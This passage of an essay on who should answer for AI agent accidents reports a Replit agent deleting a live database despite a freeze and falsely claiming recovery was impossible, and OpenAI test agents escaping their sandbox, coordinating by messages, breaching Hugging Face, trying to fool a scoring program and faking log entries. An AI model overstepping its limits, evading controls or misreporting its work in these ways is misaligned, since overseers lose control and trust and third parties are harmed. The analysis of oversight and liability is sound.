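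Reason made much the same criticism in his foreword to the aviation network's guide, writing that "no-blame" cultures failed to confront people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. Workers usually know who these people are, and seeing them go unpunished damages morale. A just culture would punish them. Alaska Airlines, for example, told staff that it would discipline them for intentionally disregarding safety, for a series of errors that showed a general lack of care, or for failing to report an incident promptly, normally within 24 hours. The last rule makes hiding an incident riskier than reporting it, but it needs an employer to enforce it.

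This only partly answers the objection, because the substitution test can excuse a bad habit that everyone shares. If most deployers let agents run overnight with access to customer records, a substitute would probably have done so too. Jack Gillum made this kind of defence in the Hyatt case when he appealed to custom. The foresight test is stricter because people can recognise a risk even when they all take it.

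Blameless review can also leave victims without answers. Dekker concedes that protecting reports may keep information from patients and their families. The tenants whose bank details leaked need to know what happened and who will compensate them, and a confidential review gives them neither answer. If the company paid their claims, Marta could speak more freely to the reviewers.

### The Replit deletion

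In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He was working without a developer and described what he wanted in plain English. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then produced a message saying that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

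Lemkin first blamed Replit, posting on X that it had gone "rogue". He also asked the agent to explain itself, and Tom's Hardware quoted its statement that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility on the company's behalf and called the deletion "unacceptable". The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic to Lemkin and noted that users could roll back database changes, according to Replit's documentation. A few days later Lemkin was warning users to be certain what data an agent could touch, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

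The agent's "confession" is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model generates a plausible explanation when someone asks for one, and this model had just made a false claim about whether the data could be recovered. Reviewers would learn more from the record of the commands it ran and from asking why it had permission to delete live data.

The foresight test counts somewhat against Lemkin. Gizmodo reports that on the seventh day, just before the deletion, the agent did something he had explicitly told it not to do. An experienced engineer would have stopped relying on written instructions and cut off the agent's access. But the substitution test compares Lemkin with other people who build software without a developer, and many of them would have trusted the freeze. They would also have found it hard to protect the data. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, on Replit's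 forum, the user jpascucci2 wrote that they tried to set up separate databases for testing and live use, but the agent deleted the database, which they then recovered.

Lemkin's conduct looks closest to what New Zealand's aviation regulator, the CAA, calls at-risk behaviour. This means someone knowingly departs from standard practice but thinks the risk is small or justified. The CAA normally responds with remedial action. But Lemkin may not have known the standard practice, in which case he made an honest error.

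Replit's engineers had less excuse, because keeping test work away from live data is basic professional practice. Yet Vanlightly, a software engineer's blog, describes another company's agent, Gemini CLI, deleting a user's files days later. Other builders were evidently exposing their users to similar risks, and the substitution test might excuse them all. Whether anyone at Replit was reckless depends on whether they knew of earlier deletions and still left the agent with access to live data. Only people inside the company could answer that, and they would be more likely to do so in a review that did not threaten their jobs.

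Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery tools and developed a mode that let users plan with the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets its own live database. Publishing an app still copies the agent's structural changes to that database, including table deletions, so a user who publishes without checking could lose data.

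Lemkin kept using Replit and later gave a talk at the company about the apps he had built with it. The repairs protect other users, which no penalty for Lemkin could have done. But he got Masad's attention by complaining in public, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* links the new databases to the backlash. Public blame of the company seems to have sped up the repairs, so the case better supports sparing individuals from blame than sparing companies.

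### Deployers with no employer, no duty to report and no trusted reviewer

NASA's system takes reports from pilots at competing airlines, mechanics and drone operators, which shows that people can report their mistakes without sharing an employer. But AOPA notes that pilots often file a report to avoid a penalty, so blameless reporting in aviation depends partly on the licensing system. AI agent deployers have no licence that a reviewer could offer to protect.

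Builders could offer a smaller incentive by promising not to close the account of anyone who promptly reports an agent's mistake. That promise would not motivate someone who runs a free AI agent on a home computer. A legal duty to report, like Denmark's, would be hard to enforce without a way to trace agents to their deployers.

A reviewer is easier to find. Reason suggests that universities could collect reports, since they have no power over the people who file them. Without a reviewer, the public record is unreliable. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated explanation that mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data.

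A reviewer might not need to wait for reports. British Airways scanned its aircraft's flight recorders for unusual events, and when one looked serious, a union representative discussed it with the crew without identifying them to managers. An independent body could do the same with the logs that builders keep of their agents' actions. But deployers would have to let outsiders see logs full of private emails and code, and many would refuse.

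Blameless review can therefore work well inside companies. OpenAI, for example, can order its staff to explain how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Among independent deployers, blameless review would mostly collect reports of near misses from conscientious volunteers. Those reports would help builders fix their tools but do little to restrain reckless deployers. People like Owen also could not report what their agents did overnight if they did not know about it.

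## The case for holding companies responsible instead of engineers

A reviewer can excuse an engineer and still expect the employer to pay for the damage. Some people think this should be the general rule. They argue that the company chooses an agent's safeguards and permissions and sets the deadlines, so colleagues who shun an engineer are punishing someone who may have decided very little. Their best recent example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

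Under vicarious liability, courts already generally make employers pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. This puts the cost on whoever controls the budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $2 million of monitoring would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 2%. The monitoring would prevent $8 million of expected damage, so a company that always paid for its accidents would buy it. If victims won compensation only one time in ten, the monitoring would save the company just $800,000, and the company wouldn't buy it. An engineer who fears for his reputation might badly want the monitoring but usually can't pay for it.

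Company liability has less effect on a start-up that would go bankrupt before it paid. It also has no effect on Owen, the hobbyist, who is not working for a company.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment with no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. They then entered Hugging Face's systems using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

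Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, so for several days even the company that deployed them did not know it was responsible.

Many agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and searching for clues about it led them to Hugging Face. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the program did not make, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

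### Chances to stop the tests

OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene. The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board and getting online without permission | Did not stop the work | Unclear; OpenAI mentions only "an internal team" |
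| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and a message board | Advised that the test need not stop | On-call response staff |
| 5–7 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | Repaired the service and resumed the tests | Not disclosed |
| 19–20 July | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems, then the link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face | Not disclosed |

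On-call staff had known about the message board since 27 June, but OpenAI says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the more serious compromise a week later. A conscientious engineer might have told them, but a company decides whether such news has a reliable route to the people in charge. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

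OpenAI also chose which safeguards to use. It turned some off so that the test would measure everything the models could do. That is a sound reason to remove filters that block hacking, but it does not explain why OpenAI left off its monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning and alert staff to trouble. A monitor that only raises an alarm would not have changed the scores, and OpenAI was already using monitors on many of its training runs.

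OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, though this may be somewhat optimistic because the company improved the monitors knowing what to look for. It also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when it ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. An individual engineer might have noticed that these protections were missing, but applying them to every internal test was a matter of company policy.

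### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke to nine of its researchers and used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

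OpenAI's and METR's accounts agree on the main events. OpenAI describes agents cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the attack had more to do with learning how the scoring program worked than with stealing answers. METR also found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes it noticed were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones, so anyone who reviews an agent's accident from its logs will have to allow for that possibility.

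METR was far less able to judge the managers. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the warning in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI also agreed that it would not cover whether the safeguards were effective or how well OpenAI had investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts METR's analysis at 91 pages and OpenAI's report at 37, but the extra pages are mostly about the agents.

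METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR reports that it made no important cuts beyond those marked in the text. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission makes METR more believable on what it did examine, but a company that can choose its investigator's questions strongly influences what the public learns.

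The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that OpenAI's technical report does not explain its employees' reasoning. He concludes that the team that saw the message board in May decided not to tell anyone senior, but OpenAI has said only that the team observed the activity. The team may have made a bad decision, or it may not have understood what it was looking at.

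### "Rogue" agents

After the incident, politicians and journalists often said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this language helps the company. A court will usually hold a company liable for carelessness only if it could have foreseen the harm. An investigator who starts by asking why the agents behaved so oddly will probably end up describing something new and surprising, which would help the company's lawyers argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If the investigator starts with the managers instead, the findings will be a series of ordinary decisions about rules, alerts and restarts.

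Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the warning on 26 May and 29 July, when OpenAI found one last version of its research models still running. They call failures like these "AI model hazards" and would treat them much as regulators treat failures of safety equipment in other industries.

The dates mostly support Nguyen and colleagues. By the time the tests resumed on 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents get online without permission, exchange messages and take over a shared service. An attack on another company was a foreseeable next step, at least for anyone who knew all three facts. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI repaired the service and closed the gaps it knew about, yet by 8 July agents had found new ones. Stopping the tests would have worked, but the managers had not shown that they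 could run them safely, which is a stronger criticism of the decision to resume.

Ranjit Singh makes a similar argument about that decision. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems manageable until the problems seemed normal. Restarting a repaired service can similarly look like a return to normal. Singh would require OpenAI's safety team to consider the evidence from every department before a restart, let the team refuse permission, and have the company record its reasons.

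Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also rejected the idea that the agents were to blame, telling CNBC on 21 September that the incident "is the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". AI companies had been asking the government to help slow the technology down, and Bessent was accusing them of trying to escape liability, according to *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the labs, argued that laws on unauthorised entry, harmful products and broken contracts already covered such cases.

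Negligence law fits this case better than laws against hacking do. Hacking laws are mainly aimed at people who break into systems on purpose, and OpenAI says no human directed the attack. A negligence claim does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI took too little care and that this caused the damage. The company's published timeline would help it do so.

Officials had done little by the time Bessent spoke. Yildirim knew of only a Senate inquiry and an investigation by Alabama's attorney general. By early November, Nguyen and colleagues could also list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and individual attorneys general in California, Montana and Florida. Government lawyers can demand documents that METR could not, including messages between managers, so they may eventually establish who decided what.

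### Companies act through people

Somebody at OpenAI looked into the 27 June alert and advised colleagues that the test could continue. That person could have advised them to stop it. Holding only the company responsible can hide such choices, much as blaming a rogue agent can. If Missouri had punished only the engineering firm after the Hyatt Regency collapse, the two engineers could have kept approving drawings for a new employer.

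The on-call staff may have had little real freedom, however. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff were unsure before. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An engineer can quote that rule to an impatient manager, and supporters of licensing hope a licence would provide similar backing. The rule also makes pausing the default, so engineers don't have to justify an objection.

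Making the company liable still puts pressure on individuals. Managers who have to pay for accidents will look for the employees who caused them, and they have the access logs to identify those employees and the power to dismiss them. Peers outside the company often can't work out who was responsible. But managers would also be judging cases in which they may be at fault themselves, and they can find it convenient to blame a junior employee.

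The argument for company responsibility therefore depends on people being able to object without losing their jobs, and the events at OpenAI that autumn test whether they can.

### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

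OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

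The researchers dispute this. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak recalls being told verbally that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished removing it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to monitors, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

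Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their concerns in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that if normal conduct could now end in sudden dismissal, their former colleagues would be "left guessing where the line is". They denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra models to the press. They also feared that the company would use their case to restrict outside auditors or end its work with METR. NPR reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI denies having abandoned its safety commitment. Roose and Newton (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* that Korbak and Balesni repeated their accusation two weeks later in their first interview.

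The published evidence does not settle which account is right. OpenAI has an interest in controlling what information leaves the company, since the transcripts METR read contained working attacks on other companies' systems. Employees can also break information rules with good intentions. OpenAI evidently does not dismiss everyone who asks for caution, because the researchers' letter mentions a petition to pace AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

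OpenAI has not published the conduct it objects to or the rules it says the fired employees broke. Nguyen and colleagues call it "telling" that the company fired people who had raised alarms, but this assumes they were fired for raising them, which is disputed.

OpenAI's process is easier to criticise than its motive. Missouri revoked the Hyatt engineers' licences only after a long hearing and written findings. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Private employers in America rarely have to do more. But colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess at the reason, and even if all of OpenAI's accusations are true, a cautious colleague may decide not to tell an outside auditor something awkward. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on what staff may share with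 auditors and letting an independent person hear disputes.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from 2024, describes a recurring pattern in which technology companies set up teams to study their products' harms and then lose interest in them. When employees complain publicly, the company breaks up the team and says that its work is now everybody's responsibility. The article's examples are Frances Haugen, who became a whistleblower at Meta, and Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired from its AI ethics team. Journalists hear much more often from employees who give up on internal channels than from those whose managers listened, so these examples cannot show how often internal complaints fail.

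### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this was no longer good enough, citing its failure to control its agents during testing. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

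Robinson blamed the way OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" rather than carelessness by his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. If he is right, criticising individual engineers there would achieve little, because good engineers were already failing to take enough care. His opinion deserves some weight because he saw the work from inside, but he is hardly neutral, since he left because he disagreed with the company.

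His resignation also shows the limits of leaving in protest. It gave the public a credible witness, but OpenAI lost someone who wanted more caution, and the resignation did not itself stop any test. OpenAI can halt its plans when its own rules require it. Constantin reports that in the same week it shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests.

### What the law requires of companies

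California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and require incident reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

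The Hugging Face incident does not fit these laws neatly. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue whether a hacking test is such a test. The European act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, which might cover the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most or all of the others, was already on sale.

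Outside reviewers may soon have a larger role under American law. Singh notes that OpenAI has backed a provision in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act that would make independent verification compulsory. If Congress passed it, investigators would no longer rely entirely on being invited, though the provision's value would depend on whether they could examine managers' decisions as well as models.

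### Protection for staff who report

SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

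That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. So even if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for what he told METR, as he believes, SB 53 might not help him. The law would be more useful to a team like the one that saw the message board in May, if its members reasonably believed the danger could become catastrophic. Many risky deployments are far less dangerous than that. An engineer who objected to Marta's mailbox agent would have to rely on ordinary employment or privacy law for protection.

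European protection is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive covers workers who report breaches of the AI Act to their employer or to the authorities. It can also protect workers who go to the press, for example when the authorities have not responded adequately to a report or when the public is in imminent danger. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, and careless testing may be legal if the AI Act exempts it.

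### Whether law replaces reputation

Law can hold companies responsible in ways that reputation cannot. A court can order OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face whatever other engineers think of OpenAI, and a regulator can fine a firm that doesn't care whether it is respected.

Colleagues can criticise only what they know about, and the law may help them learn more. They can hold a company to its published safety plan, and a whistleblower law makes it safer for an insider to reveal that the company has broken it. Incident reports could help even more, but California keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, so peers may learn that a developer had an accident without learning which one.

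These laws also act mainly on companies, so they usually put the company's reputation at stake. That can still matter, because researchers choose where to work and customers choose whose agents to trust. But it has less effect on a manager who approves a reckless test and moves to another lab before anyone finds out. Lawmakers could partly fix this by combining Singh's proposal with the engineer's seal, requiring a named person to approve every restart after a serious alert and give reasons. Under that rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to sign off on resuming the tests on 7 July, and could have refused.

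## Whether codes of ethics change what engineers do

An engineer who refuses to approve a risky test or release needs grounds for refusing. Computing's professional societies set out some in codes of ethics decades ago, and the codes are free to read. Researchers have found little evidence that reading a code changes what software engineers decide, but the main experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

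### Duties before and after release

ACM and the IEEE Computer Society wrote the 1999 *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Its duties apply to "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", including people who belong to neither society. ACM also has a code for everyone who works in computing, which it revised in 2018. The table lists the duties in the 1999 code and in ACM (2018) that matter most to someone releasing an AI agent.

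| Situation | Software Engineering Code (1999) | ACM's general code (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Approve software only with a "well-founded belief that it is safe" | Evaluate the system thoroughly, including its possible risks |
| Nobody can reliably predict the risks | No specific duty | Reassess the risk frequently, "or it should not be deployed" |
| A danger comes to light | Disclose it to appropriate people or authorities | Report it, and consider whistleblowing if leaders do nothing |
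| Harm has happened | Take responsibility for correcting and reporting errors | Undo or reduce the harm, and see that victims of a data breach hear about it |
| A colleague breaks the code | Raise it with the colleague, or with the authorities if that would be useless or dangerous | Raise it with the colleague where reasonable, and consider telling ACM |

ACM's clause on unpredictable risks, which calls for frequent reassessment, fits agents well because a deployer cannot predict every step an agent will take. Marta, whose agent emailed out tenants' bank details, left it running all weekend without reassessing the risks. But ACM does not define "frequent", so a deployer who glanced at the logs once a month could claim to have complied. ACM describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions, not an algorithm for making them. An engineer can quote it to a manager, who can easily dispute what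 it means.

The 1999 code also partly supports peer sanction. Under the code, engineers should avoid businesses that conflict with its principles, and managers must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. Engineers may not interfere unfairly in a colleague's career, but may question the colleague's competence in good faith when the public interest requires it. Someone who publicly criticises a careless deployer could cite that exception if the criticism is fair. The code of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, uses ACM's wording but replaces "computing professional" with "AI professional".

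### Complaints and expulsions

The 1999 code contains no penalties. ACM can discipline only its own members and those of its special interest groups for breaching its general code. Under ACM's 2022 procedures, a complainant normally had 180 days to report a violation. The chair of the ethics committee could then recommend anything from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. If the member objected, ACM's council held a hearing, and three-quarters of all council members had to vote for a penalty, unless the member accepted a smaller panel. ACM could also decline or postpone a complaint that was already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. That rule would cover many serious agent accidents, including the Hugging Face break-in.

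ACM receives 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code of ethics, according to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023), and 2 to 5 of them are within scope and have enough evidence to investigate. A table in the same article lists 5 to 10 investigations instead. ACM has more than 100,000 members, so even the higher figure is about one investigation a year for every 10,000 members. ACM receives far more complaints about research publications, about 100 a year.

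In June 2021 ACM's council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, published in Communications of the ACM, explains that Li had corrupted peer review at several conferences, for example by passing reviewers' names and scores to his student. ACM also banned him from publishing in its journals and proceedings until 2036. The case did not involve unsafe software. ACM generally keeps its cases confidential and made an exception for this one, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever disciplined a member for a reckless release.

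Expulsion from ACM takes away things that academics value but most working programmers can do without. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, warns that offenders can lose awards, leadership posts and access to events and online channels. ACM records sanctions in a database that only its officers and senior volunteers can search, and they use it to check people who want to take part in ACM's activities. ACM has told some offenders' employers about their cases. But employers don't generally require membership, and neither does the law, since ACM itself opposed licensing.

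Unofficial penalties can be harsher than official ones. In its 2023 article, the committee found that some computing communities had shunned offenders in ways that went beyond ACM's penalties, and that some people had been harmed professionally merely because others suspected they were under investigation. Reputation evidently matters in academic computing, where the same people review each other's papers and meet at the same conferences, but reputational damage can also hurt innocent people. The committee wanted to tell more people about serious violations, but ACM's lawyers warned that this would bring a significant risk of defamation claims.

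ACM may eventually try to extend its code of ethics to non-members. Since June 2023, its ethics committee has been exploring how the code might apply to them, according to Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*. In mid-2024, only four of the committee's 21 members worked in industry.

### An experiment with 168 people

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them that ACM's code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that strong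 ethical standards were the backbone of the culture.

Everyone then read 11 scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, such as those about collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Another involved writing software to evade a test, much as Volkswagen did to cheat emissions inspections in the Dieselgate scandal.

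Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among either students or professionals. This held after excluding the students who had barely looked at the code. In the test-evasion scenario, 43% of the professionals who had seen the code said they would write the software, compared with 38% of those who had not. Only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of ACM before the study, and 39 knew that it had a code, so the threat of expulsion would not deter most of them.

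### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is stronger than the data support. Suppose half of all professionals would choose badly in some scenario, and reading the code would reduce that to 40%, an improvement most employers would welcome. With 49 professionals who saw the code and 56 who did not, the researchers had only about an 18% chance of detecting that improvement, by a standard calculation. The code would have had to halve the bad choices, from 50% to 25%, for that chance to reach nearly 80%. The true chances were even lower because the researchers rightly corrected for running 11 tests.

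Their results include a possible example. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, but even that gap was not statistically significant. Combining each person's answers into a single score might have revealed a small effect spread across many scenarios.

The researchers told the comparison group that their company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what ACM's text adds to a general reminder about ethics. The effect might be larger at a company that had never mentioned ethics.

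The study also recorded only what participants said they would do. McNamara and colleagues chose a questionnaire partly because the people they first interviewed were reluctant to discuss ethical decisions they had faced themselves. Participants may have overstated how ethically they would act, though 40% of the professionals admitted that they would write the test-evading software. They also answered without the pressure of a real deadline or an impatient manager, which might make people forget a code they had read. But some engineers might use the code to justify a refusal to their manager, and a written scenario with two options could not show that benefit.

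Earlier research was more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies, mostly of simulated decisions in other fields, in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. They also cite two studies that found no significant effect, and one of computer misuse by employees in which codes had little effect and people's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. Codes may well help a little, but nobody has shown that the ACM's code makes software engineers more careful.

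### Students who knew about Volkswagen

Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the test-evasion scenario, and none of them said they would write the software. Of the 44 who did not mention the scandal, 12 said they would. A gap like this would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, which was too few to repeat the comparison for professionals.

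In a short review of the study, Anandayuvaraj (2022) stresses that the sample was small. The researchers also did not control which students knew the story. Students who follow news about corporate fraud may already disapprove of it more than their classmates do, and might have refused even without knowing the story.

If knowing the story did cause the difference, people who want safer agents should tell deployers about real accidents. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's live database by Replit's agent shows what can go wrong more vividly than an instruction to avoid harm. Blameless reviews could supply more such stories. Public criticism would too, and it might make other deployers more careful even if it had no effect on the person criticised.

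### Enforcement and support at work

Nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything by ignoring the code. A 2010 meta-analysis of unethical decisions at work by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, which McNamara and colleagues cite, treats having a code and enforcing one as separate influences. The experiment tested only the effect of having one. An employer that dismissed people for breaching ACM's code might get quite different results from ACM, which can only expel them from membership.

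Employers can also make a code useless. Volkswagen's software engineers objected to their managers about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. This arguably satisfied the 1999 code, which asks engineers to disclose a danger to "appropriate persons or authorities". Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that they often lacked the support they needed to deal with ethical problems. A smaller study of people who build AI, *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), concluded that organisations do too little to turn ethical guidelines into everyday procedures.

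### Instructions that developers write for agents

Some developers do turn principles into procedures by writing them down for their agents. A coding agent usually reads instruction files stored with a project's code. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used two language models to compare each section of the files with eight ethical principles published by the Australian government, and checked samples by hand.

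The study found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. It estimated that about 15% of the files its models flagged contained no such statements, and that the models missed about 11% of the files that did. Some of the statements may also just be good engineering practice that happens to match a principle.

The most common principle was accountability, which appeared in 20.6% of files. Developers mostly applied it by telling the agent to get a person's approval before it changed, published or deleted something. Of 95 accountability files read closely, 57 required approval beforehand, while only 15 called for a person to review the finished work. Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission prompt, so most of these developers were relying on a weak safeguard.

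Few of the instructions mention the public. In the files that Gao and colleagues read closely, 57% of the samples named developers, maintainers or other members of a project's community, and 20% named the software's users or society. These figures understate the protection for outsiders, because a rule against publishing passwords also protects customers it does not mention. Files about writing code also naturally focus on the people who write it. Still, the instructions resemble the rules of the ranchers and diamond dealers, which protected their own group. One software project, for example, limited each person's agents to ten proposed code changes a day so that its human reviewers could keep up.

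Fifteen of the files the researchers read closely covered whether the agent should disclose that AI had helped, and six of those had instructions to remove any such credit. Colleagues can normally still find the person responsible, because a contribution carries its author's name, but they may not know that there is an agent's work to check.

These files are in one way better evidence of what developers value than a survey, because developers wrote them for their own use and not to impress a researcher. They show that many developers think an agent should ask before doing something irreversible and should report its failures. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow these instructions, and Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails despite a similar one. The files also don't show how developers themselves behave, since someone can require an approval prompt and then click through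 it without reading.

Developers who wanted more certainty could use permission settings, or scripts that block a forbidden action. Such files made up only 1.4% of those with ethics-related content, though this may be an undercount because a script can block a deletion and contain no mention of ethics. Because the files are public, other programmers can also read them and object to a dangerous instruction before the agent hurts anyone.

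### Watching people choose an agent's settings

To find out whether a code changes conduct, researchers would have to watch people deploy agents. They could hire programmers for what looks like an ordinary job, connecting an agent to a small company's mailbox, and pay a bonus for finishing quickly. The mailbox would be a copy that could not send real email. Before starting, each programmer would receive one of four briefings, chosen at random:

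- technical instructions only;
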